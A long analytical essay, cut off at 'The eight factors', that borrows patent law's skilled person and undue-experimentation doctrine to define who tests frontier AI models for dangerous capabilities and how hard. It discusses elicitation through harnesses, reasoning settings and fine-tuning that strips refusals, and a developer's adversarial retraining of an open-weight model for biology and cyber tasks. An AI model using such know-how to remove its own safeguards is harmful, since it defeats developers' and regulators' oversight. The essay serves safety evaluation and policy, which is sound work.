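# Patent law's skilled person and undue experimentation as a standard for what an AI model can be made to do

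## Why a capability threshold must say who tests the model and how hard

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Under rules based on these tests, a company whose model has such an ability must tighten its security, restrict who may use the model, or stop developing it. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers a duty or prohibition of this kind. Most thresholds so far are in policies that companies wrote for themselves. Twelve companies had published such a policy by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), and legislators have started to rely on these policies. Under California's SB-53, a large developer risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of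 its own policy.

Nobody can tell what a model is able to do by inspecting its internal numbers, so testers give it tasks. These tasks often only stand in for the real harm, because it would be unethical to let an amateur build a weapon as a test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists the usual kinds of test: multiple-choice exams, practical tasks that the model carries out with software tools, open-ended questions that a human grades, and trials that measure how much better people do with the model's help.

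How well a model does on any of these depends partly on the tester, who tries to draw out its best performance. This is called elicitation. The tester writes the prompt, and asking the model to reason step by step may be enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The tester also builds a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, and decides how much computing time the model may use on each problem. Someone with deeper access can also fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks. A little fine-tuning easily removes a model's learned refusals. In 2024 work cited by Shah and colleagues, Glazunov and Brand raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and a few other techniques.

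### One model, two scores

A result from September 2026 shows the same dependence with the model held fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games, all solvable by humans, in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

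Those two best scores come from different settings of "reasoning effort", which governs how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran the model at six settings on each harness. A run on the Standard harness cost between about $26,000 and $50,000, and a run on the Provider Adapter between about $17,000 and $23,500. At equal settings the scores compare as follows, from the least reasoning to the most:

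| Reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.7% | 35.2% |
| low | 98.0% | 17.5% |
| medium | 98.4% | 38.6% |
| high | 99.9% | 54.8% |
| xhigh | 98.4% | 59.3% |
| max | 98.6% | 62.7% |

If a rule took effect at 80%, all six runs on the Provider Adapter would trigger it and none of the six on the Standard harness would, though all twelve use the same model. ARC Prize does not treat either column as the true one. It uses the Standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with its maker's own equipment.

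As the scores spread, people stopped mentioning the test set-up. They compared 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. OpenAI had complained in July about the effect of the set-up on scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol, with its reasoning retained and compaction switched on, solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

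ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, and the gap may be smaller on other tests. But the mechanism is not specific to puzzle games. A model that loses its earlier reasoning between steps will also do worse at a long cyberattack.

### Three readings of "can"

Thresholds usually turn on what a model "can" do, and the word has at least three readings.

A capability is *demonstrated* when someone has got the model to do it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this evidence as a lower bound, because it proves the system can do at least that much. OpenAI takes the same view of any one-time elicitation in its safety policy, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A failed test shows only that this tester did not manage it, so a developer who tests half-heartedly can stay under the threshold for a long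 time.

A capability is *merely possible* when some amount of effort, however great, would bring it out. No test can rule out such a capability. Shah and colleagues observe that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, and with enough further training the tester is adding an ability rather than finding one. A threshold that counted merely possible capabilities would catch nearly every model of any size.

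The *reasonably elicitable* range lies between the two and covers whatever a tester with a given level of skill and given means could get from the model with a given amount of work. Most drafters probably mean this, but it is the only one of the three readings that is undefined until someone specifies those three things.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how easily a developer can shift from one reading of a capability threshold to another. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of two levels for cybersecurity in its policy. Strictly, that statement is about the evidence, but a company that acts on it treats a possible capability as a real one. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold, and described this as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". The newer wording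 is close to the reasonably elicitable reading, but it doesn't specify which tools are the right ones or who has them.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to a definition. They say elicitation should aim to find the score that is likely accessible with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". This outlines a hypothetical tester but does not specify the tester's skill or budget. They consider the cautious rule of putting in more quality-weighted effort than a real attacker would, but reject it as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They conclude that how much elicitation is appropriate for a dangerous capability test "remains an open question".

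Company policies and proposals up to December 2026 do not fully specify who tests the model or how hard. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention", or can devise and execute new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. This excludes human guidance during the attack but does not limit who prepares the model beforehand or for how long. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as *Smokey, this is not Nam* quotes it, describes someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, but this is the person the model would help, who need not be the person who tests it. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025),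 signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the capabilities of potential misusers and to the expected use of the model. The summary lists computing time, tools and fine-tuning as examples but gives no quantities. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its policy, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide limits at "successive capability thresholds" but specified neither a tester nor an amount of effort.

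### What patent law has to do with it

Patent lawyers have long argued over a similar question. A patent is a right, for a limited number of years, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The state grants it in exchange for disclosure of the invention. The document has two main parts: the specification, in which the inventor teaches the invention, and the claims, which define what the patent protects. Prior art is everything publicly known before the date that counts for the patent.

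Two of the conditions for a valid patent depend on what other people in the field could have done. The first, enablement (sufficiency in Europe), requires the specification to teach them to make and use what the patent claims without undue experimentation. Sterne Kessler's *Disclosing the Undisclosable* explains that American courts judge whether experimentation is undue by eight considerations called the Wands factors. The second, non-obviousness (inventive step in Europe), bars a patent on anything they would have found obvious from the prior art. Volpe Koenig's *ChatGPT Meets the POSITA* quotes this test from the American statute.

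Courts treat the "others" as an imagined practitioner, called the person having ordinary skill in the art, or skilled person for short. They ask what that person could have achieved from a given starting point with a tolerable amount of trial and error. If the starting point is a trained model and the trial and error is elicitation, this is very nearly the question that Shah and colleagues left open.

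Legal scholars have written a good deal about how AI affects patent law's skilled person. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, asks whether a skilled person equipped with generative AI would find every invention obvious, so that nothing could be patented any more. Ni, in *The Struggling Hypothetical*, examines how AI drug discovery challenges the courts' understanding of ordinary skill. However, a brief search found no proposal to apply the patent doctrines to testing AI models, so that application is this report's own analysis, and critics have not yet examined it.

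The case for borrowing rests on six premises:

1. A capability threshold needs a named tester and a limit on effort.
2. A hypothetical person can stand for the tester. Call this figure the reference elicitor: someone whose skill, knowledge and means the threshold assumes.
3. A list of factors, like the one American courts use, can limit the effort.
4. The patent question, which courts ask as of a fixed date, carries over to models that people go on using and improving for years.
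5. Drafters can define the result in breadth and reliability, so that it is clear whether one lucky success counts.
6. A tribunal can apply all this consistently from case to case.

If premise 1 is false, there is no gap for patent law to fill. If premise 2 or 3 is false, the gap exists but patent law is the wrong way to fill it. Premises 4 and 5 concern the fit between patent law and AI, and premise 6 concerns whether the finished rule would be any better in practice than the vague ones it replaced.

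### The argument for premise 1

A capability threshold has to yield a yes or a no. If two competent testers can follow its wording and reach opposite answers, whoever picks the tester decides the result. The Astra results show that a threshold must specify both the equipment and the reasoning setting. On the Standard harness, the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. Changing the harness at the maximum setting raises the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. A spending limit would not have fixed a rule that left the equipment unspecified, because a $25,000 cap would have cut short every run on the Standard harness and none on the Provider Adapter.

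The party choosing the test set-up is also often the party on whom the duty would fall. A developer with a product to sell wants the highest score available, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. The same developer facing a prohibition has reason to prefer a plainer test. This matters even if everyone acts in good faith, because elicitation is expensive, there is always something else to try, and a team has to stop somewhere.

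*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) holds that a threshold should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be easy to resolve, so that experts looking at the results agree on whether the model has crossed it. Any dispute over the definition should happen at the design stage, before there are results. But the paper's advice on designing single tests leaves out the number of runs and the limits on messages and tool use, treating them as matters for the wider framework of risk assessment. That is reasonable if the wider framework deals with them. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%, and they found the commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them. They add that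 it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB-53. A fine is hard to defend if the company can argue that a different tester would have got a different result.

The most familiar way around premise 1 is a safety margin. Developers set an alarm level well below the dangerous one, with the gap measured in computing power or months of expected progress, so that a model should not reach the dangerous level between tests. A margin does reduce the precision a threshold needs. But developers design it mainly to cover the model's growth between tests, and they measure it from a test score, which already depends on the set-up. For the margin to cover the difference between a weak tester and a strong one, they would need to know the size of that difference, which requires a description of the strong tester.

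A developer can also act on suspicion, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. It has done the same in biology, where it treated a launch as "High" capability while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the models could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. An advantage of the rule "treat it as dangerous until you can rule it out" is that a developer gains nothing by testing carelessly, because careless testing rules nothing out. But a run of failed attempts rules out success only at the level of effort behind those attempts, so somebody must still set an effort limit by deciding how many failures, and by whom, are enough to clear a model.

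On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a more radical way to avoid this problem, using a measure that needs hardly any elicitation. The measure, perplexity, gauges how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains, and a tester can compute it without a harness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The second weakness matters more here. Perplexity is a property of the trained model, so it would be the same for Astra in both columns of the ARC-AGI-3 table, yet an attacker would exploit exactly the kind of difference those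 columns show. OpenAI itself wants perplexity "used alongside other evaluations", which need a tester.

Premise 1 seems sound, but it does not establish much. Drafters could satisfy it without patent law by specifying a test protocol with a named harness, a fixed number of attempts and a budget, roughly as ARC Prize does when it labels its scores. Such a protocol is easy to check, but it is tied to the tools available when it was written, and a developer who knows it in advance can prepare a model to pass. The description of patent law's hypothetical skilled person can instead stay the same as tools change, provided that courts and testers can agree on what that person knows.

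## The person skilled in the art and the tester of an AI model

Premise 2 is that a hypothetical person can stand for the tester. Patent law has used such a person since at least 1790, when the American Patent Act required inventors to write for "a workman or other person skilled in the art". Courts and patent offices have since defined this person's knowledge and tools fairly well. They have been vaguer about the person's ability and inventiveness, which both matter a good deal for testing AI models.

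### What the skilled person knows and can do

The "art" is the technical field. The examiners' manual of the USPTO, the American patent office, describes the person skilled in the art as a hypothetical person presumed to have known the relevant art at the relevant time. *Person skilled in the art*, the European Patent Office's guidance for its examiners, gives a fuller description: a practitioner of average knowledge and ability who knows the field's common knowledge, has access to everything in the prior art, and has the field's normal means for routine work and experiments.

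For obviousness, American patent law presumes that the skilled person knows all the prior art that is from the same field or reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem, though no real engineer has read it all. *How the Supreme Court Ghosted the PHOSITA* (Holbrook and Janis, 2024), whose title abbreviates "person having ordinary skill in the art", mentions a doctoral thesis that counted as prior art although it was available only in Germany. Holbrook and Janis defend the rule because arguing over what a practitioner would really have found makes lawsuits expensive, and leaving items out would let people patent trivial advances. For enablement, they consider it an open question whether the skilled person knows all the prior art.

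A reference elicitor modelled on the skilled person would be presumed to know every published prompting technique, harness and fine-tuning method, including those in obscure preprints. It would therefore be better informed than any real attacker. But the presumption covers only public knowledge, so it would exclude methods that a laboratory keeps private.

Many inventions draw on several fields, and the law then divides the required skill among several people. According to USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, *In re Naquin*, an American appeal decision of 1968, established that a patent teaches enough if specialists in each field can carry out the part in their specialty. In *Ex parte Zechnall* (1973), the US patent office's appeal board held that the disclosure was sufficient if someone skilled in electronic computers could make and use the invention "in cooperation with" someone skilled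 in fuel injection. The EPO also allows for a research or production team. WIPO's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* list computers and integrated circuits among the fields where a team may be more suitable.

Eliciting a dangerous capability from a model also usually takes a team. Someone has to know how to train and equip models, and someone else has to know virology or network intrusion well enough to set suitable tasks and recognise a good answer. So the reference elicitor should probably be a small group.

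### Setting the level of skill

"Ordinary" means something different in each field. The USPTO manual lists five factors that may help to fix the level of skill:

- the type of problems that people in the field meet
- earlier solutions to those problems
- how rapidly innovations come
- how sophisticated the technology is
- how well educated the field's active workers are

Some factors may be absent in a given case, and one may outweigh the rest. Older rulings listed a sixth factor, the inventor's education. Meara (2002) complained in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?* that the Federal Circuit, the court that hears American patent appeals, had set out six factors with "remarkably little guidance" on them.

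In *Ex parte Hiyamizu* (1988), the appeal board held that credentials cannot define the hypothetical skilled person. The examiner had defined that person as an engineer or scientist with a doctorate who worked at least 40 hours a week in semiconductor research. The board also held that the evidence did not show a need for a doctorate. By the same reasoning, a threshold for an AI model needs to specify more about the tester than "a machine learning engineer with five years' experience".

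The results people in the field actually achieve are better evidence, and two kinds would carry over well to AI. When several inventors make the same invention at almost the same time, American courts treat this as strong evidence of the level of ordinary skill. Similarly, if two unconnected teams get a model to carry out the same kind of attack within a few weeks of each other, that attack is probably within reach of someone with ordinary skill. Courts have also accepted a company's unpublished papers as evidence of the skill in a field, even though such papers are not prior art. A developer's private test records could be used in the same way.

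The manual also rules out using the inventor, a judge, a layman, someone skilled in a remote field, or a genius in the field at hand as the skilled person. The inventor already knows the answer and may have more than ordinary insight. A patent that only leading experts could follow would teach the rest of the field little, and few patents would survive if anything those experts found obvious were unpatentable.

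Lawyers often compare the skilled person with the reasonable person of negligence law, whose imagined conduct sets the standard of care. Holbrook and Janis agree that both stop judges and jurors from deciding by their own preferences. A juror can easily imagine being a reasonable person, but the skilled person should rarely see things as a layperson does.

Another difference that matters for AI testing is that negligence law can demand more than people in a trade usually do, while the skilled person is closer to a description of what practitioners can do. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts, although most of the trade did without them. Holbrook and Janis think the description of the skilled person should be partly a matter of policy, because a purely factual one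 would change with every new assessment of who works in the field. But they doubt that lawyers agree on what the policy is.

### How inventive the person is

In 1985 the Federal Circuit described a skilled person who follows the conventional wisdom of the field and does not set out to innovate. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the leading American case on obviousness, the Supreme Court described someone more capable, "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can often fit the teachings of several patents together like pieces of a puzzle.

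Scholars disagree about whether this creativity extends to enablement. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen argued in 2022 that the person who follows a patent's instructions is merely a user of the invention, with less practical know-how than the person who judges obviousness. Holbrook and Janis replied that scientists who reproduce other people's work also innovate, and that a jury could hardly distinguish between two kinds of skilled person in one trial.

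The EPO applies the same level of skill to inventive step and to sufficiency. Its *Definition of the skilled person*, which collects rulings by the office's boards of appeal, describes the skilled person as an experienced practitioner and an expert in a technical field. In decision T 39/93, one of those boards observed that none of the accepted definitions gives this expert any inventive ability.

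In Britain, Lord Reid described the skilled technician in *Technograph v Mills & Rockley* (1972) as able to absorb any number of earlier patents but "incapable of a scintilla of invention". British courts also differ from the EPO in accepting, since *Schlumberger v EMGS* (2010), that the skilled team for obviousness may differ from the one for sufficiency. China's examination guidelines describe a skilled person who knows the field's common technical knowledge, has access to its existing technology and can use routine experimental methods, but has no creative ability.

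The four systems differ less in practice than their wording suggests. All of them allow routine experiments, and the EPO expects its uninventive expert to look for ideas in neighbouring fields, or even remote ones if the problem prompts it. But they still differ, and an existing treaty has not resolved the difference. Article 29.1 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to make patent applicants disclose an invention clearly and completely enough for "a person skilled in the art" to carry it out. TRIPS does not define that person, so a country can comply fully whether its skilled person is creative or uninventive. The WIPO guidelines come closer to a shared definition, but it does not mention creativity, and the guidelines do not bind national offices deciding whether to grant a patent.

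An AI treaty that borrowed only the phrase would have the same weakness. A tester without any creativity would apply published methods as described, while a tester of ordinary creativity would combine a harness from one paper with a fine-tuning method from another, and might push a model over a threshold that the first tester had not reached. Drafters would have to specify the tester's degree of creativity in the threshold. Ordinary creativity in the American sense seems the least they should assume, since real attackers may be creative.

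### Four candidates for the reference elicitor

An *ordinary user* types requests into the finished product. Most people use a model this way, but very little of the danger comes from such use, as one of OpenAI's own tests shows. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model, as released, scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological risk because it refused to answer. If a threshold were based on what an ordinary user could get from the model, the model would be judged on that zero. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, it scored above the human experts' baseline.

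Professional evaluators, who work for government institutes and specialist firms, most closely resemble patent law's skilled person. They publish methods, and a tribunal could hear evidence about what a competent evaluator does. But a whole profession can lag behind, as the court recognized in *T.J. Hooper*. Evaluators often work in a hurry and with only the access a developer grants, so a standard based on their habits could make those limits part of the law.

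The *developer's own team* knows the model best, and if it gets the model to do something dangerous, the model certainly has that capability. But the team is in the position of the inventor, whom patent law excludes because its test is what other people could do. The developer's staff are still the right testers for one kind of threshold, which concerns whether a model will speed up AI research inside the company, because they are the people who would be using it.

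For misuse, the natural choice of skilled person is a *capable adversary*, which is what Shah and colleagues meant by a "motivated bad actor". Nobody can call such a person as an expert witness, so somebody has to write a description of the adversary and somebody else has to play that role.

### OpenAI plays the adversary

When testing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This adversary could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train the finished model much further. The researchers then took that role themselves and used OpenAI's own training methods to try to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

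The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. OpenAI had rated o3, an older model, below its "High" level. The retrained model was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. This finding applies to a model from August 2025, not to later open-weight models.

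This describes a reference elicitor better than anything in the policies and proposals discussed so far, because it covers skill, means and money, but it is still imprecise. "Seven figures" can mean anything from one million dollars to just under ten. According to the model card, training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost roughly four to six million dollars at a rental price of two to three dollars an hour. The assumed budget could therefore have paid for the computing in the original training run, so this adversary differs from a rival developer mostly in expertise, which is the vaguest part of the description.

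The adversary described also differs from the team that did the work. Wallace and colleagues say they simulated a realistic adversary, but they used OpenAI's most effective internal techniques to estimate what the most sophisticated actors could do. This is sensible for a negative result, because if a stronger team fails, a weaker one with similar time and data will probably fail too. If the result had been positive, it would have been unclear whether the adversary they described could have achieved it.

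The comparison with other companies' open-weight models was also uneven. OpenAI did not retrain those models, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what an adversary could get from them. The error was on the cautious side, since it made gpt-oss seem to add more to the existing risk than it did. A regulator who had to treat several developers alike would need to apply one reference elicitor to all their models.

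### The elicitor and the novice

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors", meaning help they could not have got elsewhere, towards creating known biological threats. The threshold does not mention well-funded adversaries. The novice may be called the *reference user*, the person whose gain from the model counts towards the threshold. The reference elicitor is whoever prepares the model beforehand. The two can be different people, just as the engineer who builds a machine from a patent is seldom the customer who runs it.

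The person who prepares a model can be far more skilled than the person who uses it, because preparation needs to happen only once. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, so a novice can use one without knowing how to remove them. They add that building some of their own training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, and they treat their result as helping to estimate an upper bound on what novices could gain.

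A drafter who merges the roles of elicitor and user will get the wrong answer. If the novice has to do the eliciting, the test misses what a more skilled person could have prepared. If the testers instead measure the gain of the expert who prepared the model, it may look small because the expert already knew most of the material. In cybersecurity, however, a single skilled group may fill both roles, since Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm there to come from advanced attackers who use AI to enlarge their operations. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity excludes human intervention during the attack, so it leaves hardly any role for a user but still requires an elicitor.

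### The ordinary practitioner and the ablest attacker

Patent law uses the ordinary practitioner as its standard because exchanging a patent for disclosure is fair if the field as a whole can use what the inventor teaches. It does no harm if a few brilliant people could have managed with less. This reasoning does not apply to safety, because those few people may pose all the risk from a dangerous capability.

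Suppose that only one in a hundred members of some group is skilled enough to get a model to show a certain capability. The ordinary member fails, so the model passes a test that assumes an ordinary member. But if 200 members try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Releasing a model's weights increases the number of people who can try, and therefore the likely skill of the best of them.

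The obvious reply is to redefine the art. "Ordinary" means ordinary within some group, and the ordinary practitioner in a demanding field is very good. In *In re Wands*, the court found a high level of skill among antibody researchers generally. A threshold could likewise define the art as professional network intrusion, or as weapons work in a state laboratory, and assume an ordinary practitioner of that art. Privacy law and security certification already describe hypothetical attackers in a similar way.

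This reply answers much of the objection, but it leaves the drafters of a capability threshold to decide which attackers count. Patent lawyers identify the art by reading the patent, and a threshold has no equivalent document. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) names both terrorists and state-affiliated actors in one sentence as adversaries an AI model might help, yet the ordinary member of one group may have a thousand times the budget of the ordinary member of the other. The result therefore depends mostly on which group the drafters choose, and patent doctrine contains no guidance on that choice.

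Redefining the art does not solve this problem either, because every group has some members who are abler than the ordinary one. When Shah and colleagues test safeguards, they compensate for attackers' greater effort by giving the red team, the testers who play the attacker, extra advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. A threshold could similarly assume the ablest member of the group who is likely to try, instead of the ordinary member. This would depart from patent law's requirement of ordinary skill but keep the other parts of the standard: presumed knowledge of everything published, normal equipment, a team where fields meet, and evidence of what people in the field really achieve. Premise 2 holds only with this change, and only if the drafters state which group they mean.

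### A field that may be too young

Even in a well-chosen group, skills may be too unsettled for anyone to say what an ordinary practitioner can do. Elicitation has no licensing body or standard training, and its methods change within months. The "rapidity with which innovations are made" would outweigh every other factor on the USPTO's list. AI assistants may also be raising the skill of both testers and attackers.

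The Federal Circuit faced this problem in *Chiron v. Genentech* (2004). Chiron relied on patent applications from the mid-1980s for antibodies against a breast cancer antigen. Its claims also covered chimeric antibodies, which combine material from two species and which scientists first reported making in 1984. The court called chimeric antibodies nascent technology and required a "specific and useful teaching" of how to make them, because in such a new field the skilled person has little or no knowledge apart from the patentee's instructions. Chiron's 1985 and 1986 applications gave no such teaching, and Chiron lost the case.

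This rule would have the opposite effect if it were applied to AI unchanged. In patent law, a skilled person who knows little makes things harder for the applicant, who has to teach more, whereas a reference elicitor who knows little helps the developer, because the model then stays under the threshold. Drafters would need to reverse the presumption, so that the threshold is based on the higher of the plausible levels of elicitation when the ordinary level is uncertain.

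Elicitation is also probably not as new as chimeric antibodies were in 1985. Tools, step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts are widely used, and fine-tuning is older still. American law does not always require a separate finding on the level of skill. The USPTO manual cites a ruling that a court may rely on the prior art itself if it reflects an appropriate level. Published evaluations of comparable models could similarly show the level of skill for established techniques. They would be a poor guide to techniques that the best laboratories and attackers have developed privately, for which the developer's own test records are likely to be the only evidence a tribunal can get.

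## Undue experimentation in patent law

Describing the tester does not settle how long the tester may keep trying. Patent law limits the effort through the rule against undue experimentation, which American courts have applied for over a century without setting a number of hours, dollars or attempts. Premise 3, that a list of factors can limit the effort, therefore depends on whether the courts have found another kind of limit.

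### Preliminary tests on ore

The USPTO manual traces the standard to *Minerals Separation v. Hyde*, a 1916 U.S. Supreme Court case about a patent on a way of separating metal from crushed ore. Metallurgists already knew that oil clings to metal-bearing particles and not to the surrounding rock, but their processes used too much oil to be worthwhile on poor ores. One process used oil amounting to 4–10% of the weight of the metal-bearing matter. The new process used a fraction of 1% of the weight of the ore and relied on air beaten into the mixture, which produced a froth that carried 70–80% of the mineral content to the surface.

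The patent's owners sued Hyde for infringement, and he replied that the patent was invalid because anyone with a new ore had to run preliminary tests to find the best amount of oil and degree of agitation. The Court called this objection untenable. Ores vary infinitely, so no patent could prescribe the treatment for each one, and the law requires certainty "not greater than is reasonable, having regard to their subject matter". The evidence also showed that people in the trade could apply the process successfully. They had to adjust two settings within a known range, whereas the inventors had spent years varying the oil, water, acid and agitation before they found the process.

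Later courts added the word "undue", which does not appear in that passage or in the American statute. In *In re Angstadt* (1976), the court stressed that the key word was "undue", not "experimentation". The patent office's appeal board added in *In re Jackson* (1982) that the test is "not merely quantitative". The board accepted a considerable amount of experimentation if it is merely routine, or if the specification gives reasonable guidance on the direction it should take.

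So a long search can be acceptable, but an application can be rejected for vague instructions even if the search might be short. In *In re Colianni* (1977), the applicant claimed a method of mending broken bones with "sufficient" ultrasonic energy. He did not define "sufficient" or explain how to choose the intensity, frequency or duration, and the court upheld the patent office's rejection.

The Federal Circuit's *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2026) cites *Idenix v. Gilead* (2019) for the point that a substantial amount of experimentation can be undue "even if routine".

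### Ten fusions and 143 cell lines

The factors are named after the Federal Circuit's decision in *In re Wands* (1988). Jack Wands and two co-inventors had applied in 1980 for a patent on a test for hepatitis B. The test used antibodies, proteins that bind to a particular foreign molecule, to detect a protein on the surface of the virus. The claims required IgM antibodies, a class that specialists had avoided for such tests. The antibodies also had to bind strongly, with an affinity constant of at least 10⁹ M⁻¹.

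To make such an antibody, a researcher injects a mouse with the viral protein, removes its spleen and fuses the spleen's antibody-producing cells with tumour cells. The few cells that fuse successfully can each multiply indefinitely, forming a cell line that produces a single kind of antibody. The researcher then screens the cell lines for an antibody with the right properties. The patent office conceded that the inventors' methods were either well known or adequately described, so the only dispute was whether finding a suitable antibody took undue experimentation.

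The inventors had given the patent office a full record of their work. They had carried out ten fusions before applying. The first four failed and the other six succeeded, yielding 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound well in a commercial test kit. The inventors chose nine of these, from two of the fusions, for further analysis. Four met every requirement of the claims, two produced IgM antibodies whose affinity the inventors never measured, and three produced a different class of antibody. The inventors froze the other 134 cell lines because they already had what they needed.

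The patent office's board divided the four successful hybridomas by all 143 and got a success rate of 2.8%. It also pointed out that the four came from only two of the ten fusions, and concluded that the method was unpredictable. Wands divided the four by the nine that were fully tested and got 44%.

The court sided with Wands. Nobody had finished testing the frozen cell lines, so the office could not count them as failures. At worst they were no evidence of the chance of success, and at best they showed that the method produced plenty of promising material. The court called the office's position absurd because, under it, the more cell lines an inventor made and saved without testing, the less predictable his results would look.

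The court also did not treat the four failed fusions as evidence of undue experimentation. Wands explained that the inventors had not yet learned to fuse cells properly, and six successes in a row made this believable. People of ordinary skill in the field already knew the technique, so they would not have to learn it as the inventors had. The specification gave considerable guidance and working examples, and the general level of skill was high.

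### What counts as one experiment

In both percentages, each cell line counts as one attempt, but the court held that an "experiment" in this field is the entire effort to make an antibody against a particular target, from immunising the animal to screening the results. Practitioners expect to discard cell lines along the way, so a negative one is part of the ordinary work. Wands had carried out the whole procedure three times and obtained at least one suitable antibody each time. The three apparently include an eleventh fusion made after the application.

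The same laboratory record therefore supports several success rates:

| What counts as an attempt | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each strongly binding cell line, tested or not | 4 of 143 | 2.8% |
| Each fusion before the application | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Each cell line analysed further | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Each full procedure, as the court counted | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The court's count is generous, since it leaves out the four fusions that failed. If they count as attempts, the rate is three out of seven. But the court based its choice of unit on how people in the field organise their work, which did not depend on which party it favoured. A rule about eliciting abilities from an AI model would similarly need to specify whether an attempt is one run of the model or a whole project of preparing and testing it.

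The court also refused to set a minimum success rate. In a footnote, it said that even a 2.8% success rate would not have required it to find undue experimentation, because that finding depends on the circumstances of each case and not solely on "a particular numerical cutoff". Neither side had offered evidence of how many cell lines people in the field would consider too many to screen.

Simple arithmetic supports the court. At a success rate of 2.8%, and assuming the cell lines are independent, someone who tests 100 of them has about a 94% chance of finding at least one that qualifies. Whether testing 100 is a heavy burden depends on how much work each test takes, which the success rate doesn't measure. Researchers often screened hundreds of cell lines at a time for binding, which was fairly easy, but measuring affinity took more labour.

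Judge Pauline Newman dissented in part. She agreed that the inventors did not have to deposit more samples of their cell lines with a public collection, but she thought their data did not support claims to all antibodies of this kind. Wands had argued statistically that he was unlikely to have picked the only four good cell lines out of 143. If only four had qualified, a random draw of nine would have included all four about once in 130,000 draws, so the argument is strong if the choice was random. But the patent office pointed out that nobody had shown that the nine he tested were chosen at random. Newman wrote that, in any case, Wands did not "prove the right point", because he needed to show that results were reasonably predictable across everything he claimed. In her view, four examples did not show that.

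Newman and the majority were partly answering different questions. The majority focused on whether a skilled person could obtain a suitable antibody without excessive effort, and there was good evidence that one could. Newman was concerned with whether the teaching justified so broad a right, which is harder to establish from a few successes.

### The eight factors

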